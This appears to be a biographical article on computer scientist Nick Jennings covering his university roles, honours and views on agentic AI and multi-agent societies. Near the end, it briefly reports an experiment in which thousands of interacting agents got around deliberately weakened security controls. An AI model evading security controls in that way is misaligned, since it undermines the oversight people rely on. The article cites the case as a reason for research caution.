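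A fellowship scheme for young researchers is more clearly linked to the post, but it started after Jennings left. The Royal Academy of Engineering says the scheme supports unclassified basic research on topics that interest the intelligence, security and defence communities. Anthony Finkelstein, then Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, welcomed the first four fellows in Engineering Update. He had succeeded Jennings in December 2015, according to the government page *Anthony Finkelstein*.

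### Imperial College London

Jennings enjoyed working across many sciences in government and looked for a university job that would let him continue. He had already been deputy head of school for research and then associate dean for research and enterprise at Southampton, according to his government biography. In 2016 Imperial made him vice-provost for research and enterprise.

A vice-provost is a deputy to the provost, who oversees a university's academic work. Jennings described the research half of his job as taking a strategic view of everything under way at Imperial, with the ability to "influence and to lead it". He gave particular attention to research that crossed disciplines, because he thought few large social problems fitted within one. The enterprise half covered relations with industry and the companies that staff and students started.

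Jennings knew about start-ups from his time at Southampton, where the founders of Aerogility had approached him about his work on multi-agent systems. Aerogility's product uses agents to simulate aircraft and their engines, to help operators plan repairs better. He found the pace very different from academic life, because the company depended on getting customers and lived "from day to day and week to week". He was still working with it nearly twenty years later.

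In October 2021, Loughborough University listed six start-ups he was involved with. At least four, including the cybersecurity company Darktrace and Rebellion Defence, worked in security or defence. The university did not say when these links began or what they involved, so it is unclear how many resulted from his government post.

Jennings also continued to speak about security. In a talk at an Imperial event on high-performance computing, he argued that attacks were becoming harder to guard against as more systems were connected, and that society needed sophisticated cybersecurity to get the most out of digital technology (Evanson, *"Internet of things" makes us vulnerable to cyber-attack*).

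Jennings gave his fullest account of the Imperial job in his Archives of IT interview, where he talked about its aims without singling out any decision or programme. The interview took place on 12 March 2020, just before the UK's first Covid lockdown, so it does not cover his last year and a half there. While at Imperial, he also joined the governing body of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had helped fund ALADDIN and ORCHID.

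### Vice-chancellor of Loughborough

Loughborough University announced in 2021 that Jennings would become its ninth vice-chancellor. He succeeded Robert Allison, who had held the post for nine years. Christine Hodgson, who chaired the university's Council, said Jennings was chosen for his research, leadership experience, understanding of higher education and love of sport.

His full title is Vice-Chancellor and President, and Loughborough University sets out the main duties:

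- **Strategy:** drawing up the university's strategic and operational plans and carrying them out once Council, the governing body, has approved them
- **Academic affairs:** chairing Senate, the senior academic body
- **Finances and operations:** making sure that the university runs in a sustainable way
- **Outside relations:** building links with partners and supporters in the UK and abroad
- **Regulation:** serving as accountable officer to the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator

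As vice-chancellor, Jennings has more direct authority than he had as a government adviser, when his influence depended on persuading other people. But he still needs Council's approval for his plans, and he also answers to the regulator.

When Jennings's appointment as vice-chancellor was announced, Loughborough said it was in the top ten of every national league table, and it ranked first in the world for sports-related subjects in the 2021 QS rankings. Jennings said he wanted to build on the university's research and make it more visible. He also promised to advance equality, diversity and inclusion, and saw opportunities to try new things at the London campus in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. He said that, as the first member of his family to go to university, he knew what a good university education could do for social mobility.

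Jennings had already applied his research to sport. Working with UK Sport, he used algorithms that combine information from different sources to assess and predict race conditions for the British sailing team at the 2012 Olympics. The team won one gold and four silver medals. Loughborough's profile of Jennings lists winning Olympic medals among the uses of his systems, but it does not show how much the predictions helped.

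The figures that the university publishes about his research suggest how his work has changed since he arrived:

| | On arrival, October 2021 | Later profile |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants won | £33 million | £33 million |
| Articles published | 680 | more than 700 |
| Co-authors | more than 400 | 500 |
| PhD students graduated | more than 50 | 55 |
| Citations | 87,000 | more than 100,000 |

The later profile includes an award from 2024, so it covers at least two more years. Jennings has kept publishing, and other researchers have cited his work many thousands more times. His grant total is unchanged, which suggests that he has won little or no new research money of his own as vice-chancellor, although both totals are rounded.

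## Honours and public views on AI

Jennings received two of his highest research honours in 2026, nearly five years into running Loughborough. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the oldest conference in the field, gave him its Award for Research Excellence, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) gave him its Faraday Medal. By then companies were investing heavily in AI agents, and Jennings used the attention to argue that the field was concentrating too much on making each agent cleverer.

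### What the awards were for

| Year | Honour | Awarded by | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Computers and Thought Award | IJCAI | Practical agent architectures and applied work on multi-agent systems |
| 2003 | Autonomous Agents Research Award | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Current work that is an important influence on the field (general purpose of the award) |
| 2016 | Companion of the Order of the Bath (CB) | The Crown | Services to computer science and national security science |
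| 2020 | Lovelace Medal | BCS, the UK's professional body for computing | Outstanding contribution to understanding and advancing computing (general purpose of the medal) |
| 2022 | Fellow of the Royal Society (FRS) | Royal Society | No separate reason; its profile calls him a founder of multi-agent systems |
| 2026 | Award for Research Excellence | IJCAI | Algorithms for coordinating agents, principles of human-agent teamwork, and pioneering applications |
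| 2026 | Faraday Medal | IET | Founding role in agentic AI and multi-agent systems |

The Computers and Thought Award goes to outstanding young scientists. The earlier winners listed by IJCAI (1999) include Hector Levesque, whose work with Philip Cohen on joint intentions was the starting point for Jennings's thesis. Smith explained in *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2026 award winners* (2026) that the Award for Research Excellence is for consistently good research over a whole career. The 2026 citation adds teamwork between people and agents, which Jennings took up in ORCHID, long after the Computers and Thought Award. His employer, Loughborough University, counts him as only the third UK-based winner in 40 years (*Vice-Chancellor receives one of artificial intelligence's highest international honours*, 2026).

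Jennings was the third winner of the ACM award, according to *ACM SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award*, from the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. He shared the Lovelace Medal with Ian Horrocks and Michael Wooldridge, both of Oxford, according to Imperial College London's *AI pioneer recognised for outstanding contribution to computing* (2020). BCS's *Lovelace Medal* lists Jennings and Wooldridge, who often wrote together, in a single entry.

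The CB is the only honour in the table that refers to his government work. He received it in the 2016 New Year Honours, just after he left the national security post, so the government evidently valued his work there. But the official reason, which the Royal Society's *Professor Nicholas Jennings CB FREng FRS* repeats, does not mention a specific achievement.

The Faraday Medal has the boldest citation, crediting Jennings with defining the fundamental concepts of the field and developing its first real-world applications (IET, 2026). This is generous, because he was one of several founders. He took the idea of joint intentions from Cohen and Levesque, and his first industrial applications came out of the multi-partner ARCHON project.

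The IET also says his work has saved lives after disasters, won Olympic medals and monitored climate change. The Royal Society, the speaker's biography in IJCAI's *Invited Talks* (2026) and the Manchester Prize's *Nick Jennings* make the same three claims in almost the same words. All four probably drew on a biography from Jennings or his university, in which case the repetition is not independent evidence that his work saved lives.

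Jennings is also a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and a member of the Academia Europaea, according to Archives of IT.

Jennings also won two awards for specific papers. IFAAMAS (2018) gave one to two papers, from 2000 and 2003, that he wrote with Wooldridge and others on Gaia, a method for analysing and designing multi-agent systems. IFAAMAS (2024) gave the other to a 1998 paper by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings on how an agent decides what to offer in a negotiation. IFAAMAS described the 1998 paper as one of the foundations of automated negotiation, and noted that it had been cited 1,681 times and had outlined the aims of a contest for negotiating programs that began in 2010.

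### The interview of March 2020

Jennings spoke to Archives of IT about the future of AI on 12 March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. He called AI a powerful computing technology but "not magic", and thought the field could not deliver everything people were promising in the time they expected. He worried that public interest was going "slightly over the top" and that the field was heading for a "trough of disillusionment". The phrase comes from the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall when products disappoint, and recover as people learn what the technology is good for.

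He was more hopeful about the longer term. He expected that within ten years AI would transform parts of healthcare, help manage energy and climate change, and tailor education to each learner throughout their life.

By August 2026 the field had not gone through a trough. Jennings noted in *The Age of AI Societies* (2026), a post on his university blog, that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other companies were investing heavily in AI agents and that analysts expected unusually fast adoption.

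Jennings's warning looks wrong as a forecast for the whole field. He may still have been right about some uses, since heavy investment does not prove that the products work well everywhere. He did not say which promises he doubted or when disappointment would come.

Jennings also doubted that machines would ever match people at everything. His main reason came from disaster response, where the automated plans worked but people still wanted to adjust them, sometimes on instinct and sometimes because they knew something missing from the data.

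Better software could eventually match an experienced responder's instinct, but even a very capable system cannot plan around a flooded road that nobody has reported to it. Such missing knowledge is a stronger reason than instinct to keep people involved, although that reason will weaken as sensors and shared records fill more of the gaps.

He therefore expected most AI to work in partnership with people, supporting them while they stayed in control. Full automation might suit some cases, but he did not think it would become the norm.

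He also liked to see AI as "a challenger or as a checker for human decision-making", because he valued variety in how people reach decisions. This reverses the common arrangement, in which a person approves a machine's proposals. For example, a doctor might make a diagnosis, and the software would then look for reasons to doubt it. This helps only to the extent that the doctor and the software make different mistakes. If each misses one case in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one case in a hundred.

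Jennings called himself an optimist about jobs and acknowledged that opinion in his field varied widely. He thought AI would automate some of today's tasks but also create new work, with "significant employment for humans for the foreseeable future". He based this view on his belief that people will always have a unique place in society, and gave no economic evidence or dates.

### Advising on AI policy

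At the time of the interview, Jennings belonged to the AI Council, an independent committee that the UK government set up in 2019. He joined while still at Imperial College London, according to the college's *Vice Provost joins UK Government’s AI Council*. Other members included Wendy Hall, whose research group he had taken over at Southampton, and Mark Walport, who had led the network of government scientific advisers. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers, according to the UK Government's *AI Council*.

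The Council had to promote AI as well as advise on it. According to the UK Government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, its purpose was to help the sector grow and encourage businesses to adopt AI and use it ethically. One of its main tasks was to improve public understanding and tackle "negative perceptions". This is in slight tension with Jennings's complaint in 2020 that people expected too much of AI, but the two are compatible, since some people may overestimate AI while others distrust it for poor reasons, and he wanted people to understand both what AI can and cannot do. He praised the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, as a place where industry, government and the public could find out "what's real and what's not".

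The Council also worked on AI skills and on safe and legal ways of sharing data. It published an AI Roadmap with recommendations for the government's strategy, and a study with the Ada Lovelace Institute of three legal mechanisms for looking after data responsibly. The UK Government's *AI Council* (2023), a notice about its closure, says the Council advised on subjects including national security, defence and regulation. The notice credits it with a key role in the National AI Strategy and a white paper on AI regulation.

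The government credits this work to the Council as a whole, so the recommendations are poor evidence of what any one member thought about regulation, though Jennings's background in national security would have been useful for some of the work. The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, as its members' fixed terms were ending. The government planned to replace it with a wider group of experts and invited former members to continue as individual advisers.

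Jennings has also chaired the Manchester Prize, a government-backed competition for AI that benefits the public. In 2026 the IET described him as a vice-president of the Royal Academy of Engineering. Loughborough University says he has advised government and industry on developing AI and deploying it safely, but gives no examples.

### Agentic AI and "AI societies"

In 2026, Jennings set out his more recent views in a blog post on 17 August, his IJCAI award lecture in Bremen the next day, and an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

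Jennings uses "agentic AI" to mean systems that act on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions. His definition of an agent in *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it’s artificial societies* is broad enough to cover the ones in his doctoral work, but today's agents can also use software tools, write and run code, and work for long periods. He imagines a person's agent negotiating a mortgage with the bank's agent, or arranging surgery with the hospital's.

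Jennings argues that the technology is new but builds on older science. In the earliest systems, tens of agents cooperated on a common objective. Researchers later turned to agents with different owners and sometimes competing aims, which required methods for negotiating, forming teams and deciding which agents to trust.

This is a fair account of the research on how agents interact. It applies less well to the language models inside many current agents, which came mainly from a different line of research. Jennings could write a rule that made the agents in GRATE* report a problem. Developers can instruct or train a language model to report problems, but they cannot be sure it will.

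GI's *IJCAI 2026* (2026), the German Informatics Society's daily report from the conference, says that in the lecture Jennings described the adoption of agentic AI as among the most aggressive of any emerging technology. He also placed it at the "peak of inflated expectations", the stage of the hype cycle just before the trough. He had said something similar about AI in general six years earlier. He joked that every company's IT department would become "the HR department of agentic AI", and ended by saying that agentic AI was here to stay. IJCAI (2026) has published a recording of the lecture.

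Jennings's main argument in the blog post is about what researchers should work on next. He distinguishes cognitive intelligence, the ability of a single system to reason, learn and plan, from social intelligence, which covers cooperation, negotiation and trust. He says few interesting problems involve an agent working alone. A company's purchasing agent, for example, has to deal with suppliers and banks that each have their own information and aims. A central system cannot simply decide for all of them, because they want to keep control of their own decisions.

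More capable agents would not remove this difficulty, because a buyer's agent would still bargain for a low price and a seller's agent for a high one. In the 1998 negotiation experiments, a deal was always possible, but agents that conceded late often failed to reach one. Each agent followed its tactic correctly, and the failures resulted from how the two tactics interacted.

Jennings goes further and writes that the next breakthrough in AI "will not come from smarter agents". He cites his own projects, in which the hard part was always the interaction. This is unsurprising, because he had chosen problems that involved many parties. A single system can write a program or prove a theorem without bargaining with anyone, so smarter agents could still bring breakthroughs in tasks like these.

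He also compares AI with human civilisation, which grew because large numbers of people learned to cooperate and build institutions. The comparison is weakened by the fact that human brains changed little while those institutions developed, whereas AI models change within months. Rules designed for one generation of agents may therefore not suit the next. The more cautious claim in his lecture abstract, that the next frontier lies "not simply" in more capable agents, is easier to defend.

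David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist who also won an IJCAI award that year, made a similar case the day after Jennings's lecture. According to his abstract in IJCAI's programme, capable agents do not produce collective intelligence by themselves, and the result depends on the incentives and institutions that govern them. Parkes has spent much of his career designing such incentives, so both men were recommending the kind of research they do. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement from someone outside the field would be.

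### Caution about groups of agents

The article for The Conversation also contains Jennings's clearest statement about danger. He considers it unhelpful to divide the future of AI into "utopia or catastrophe". He is criticising how people frame the debate, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

Jennings is concerned that a group of agents can be harder to predict than any of its members. In a supply chain, for example, every agent might do what its designer intended while the whole system behaves badly. He also cites an experiment involving OpenAI and the technology platform Hugging Face, in which thousands of agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and got around security controls that the experimenters had deliberately weakened. He thinks this is a reason for researchers to be cautious, but not to "down tools".

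Jennings wants people to remain part of these systems, as he did in 2020. In the blog post he says that they contribute judgement, experience, an understanding of context, and accountability. Accountability, unlike the others, does not depend on ability, so a hospital may still want a named person to answer for a decision even if its software makes better ones than people do. He does not say how people can stay "appropriately involved" as agents become more independent, but lists this among the questions researchers need to answer.
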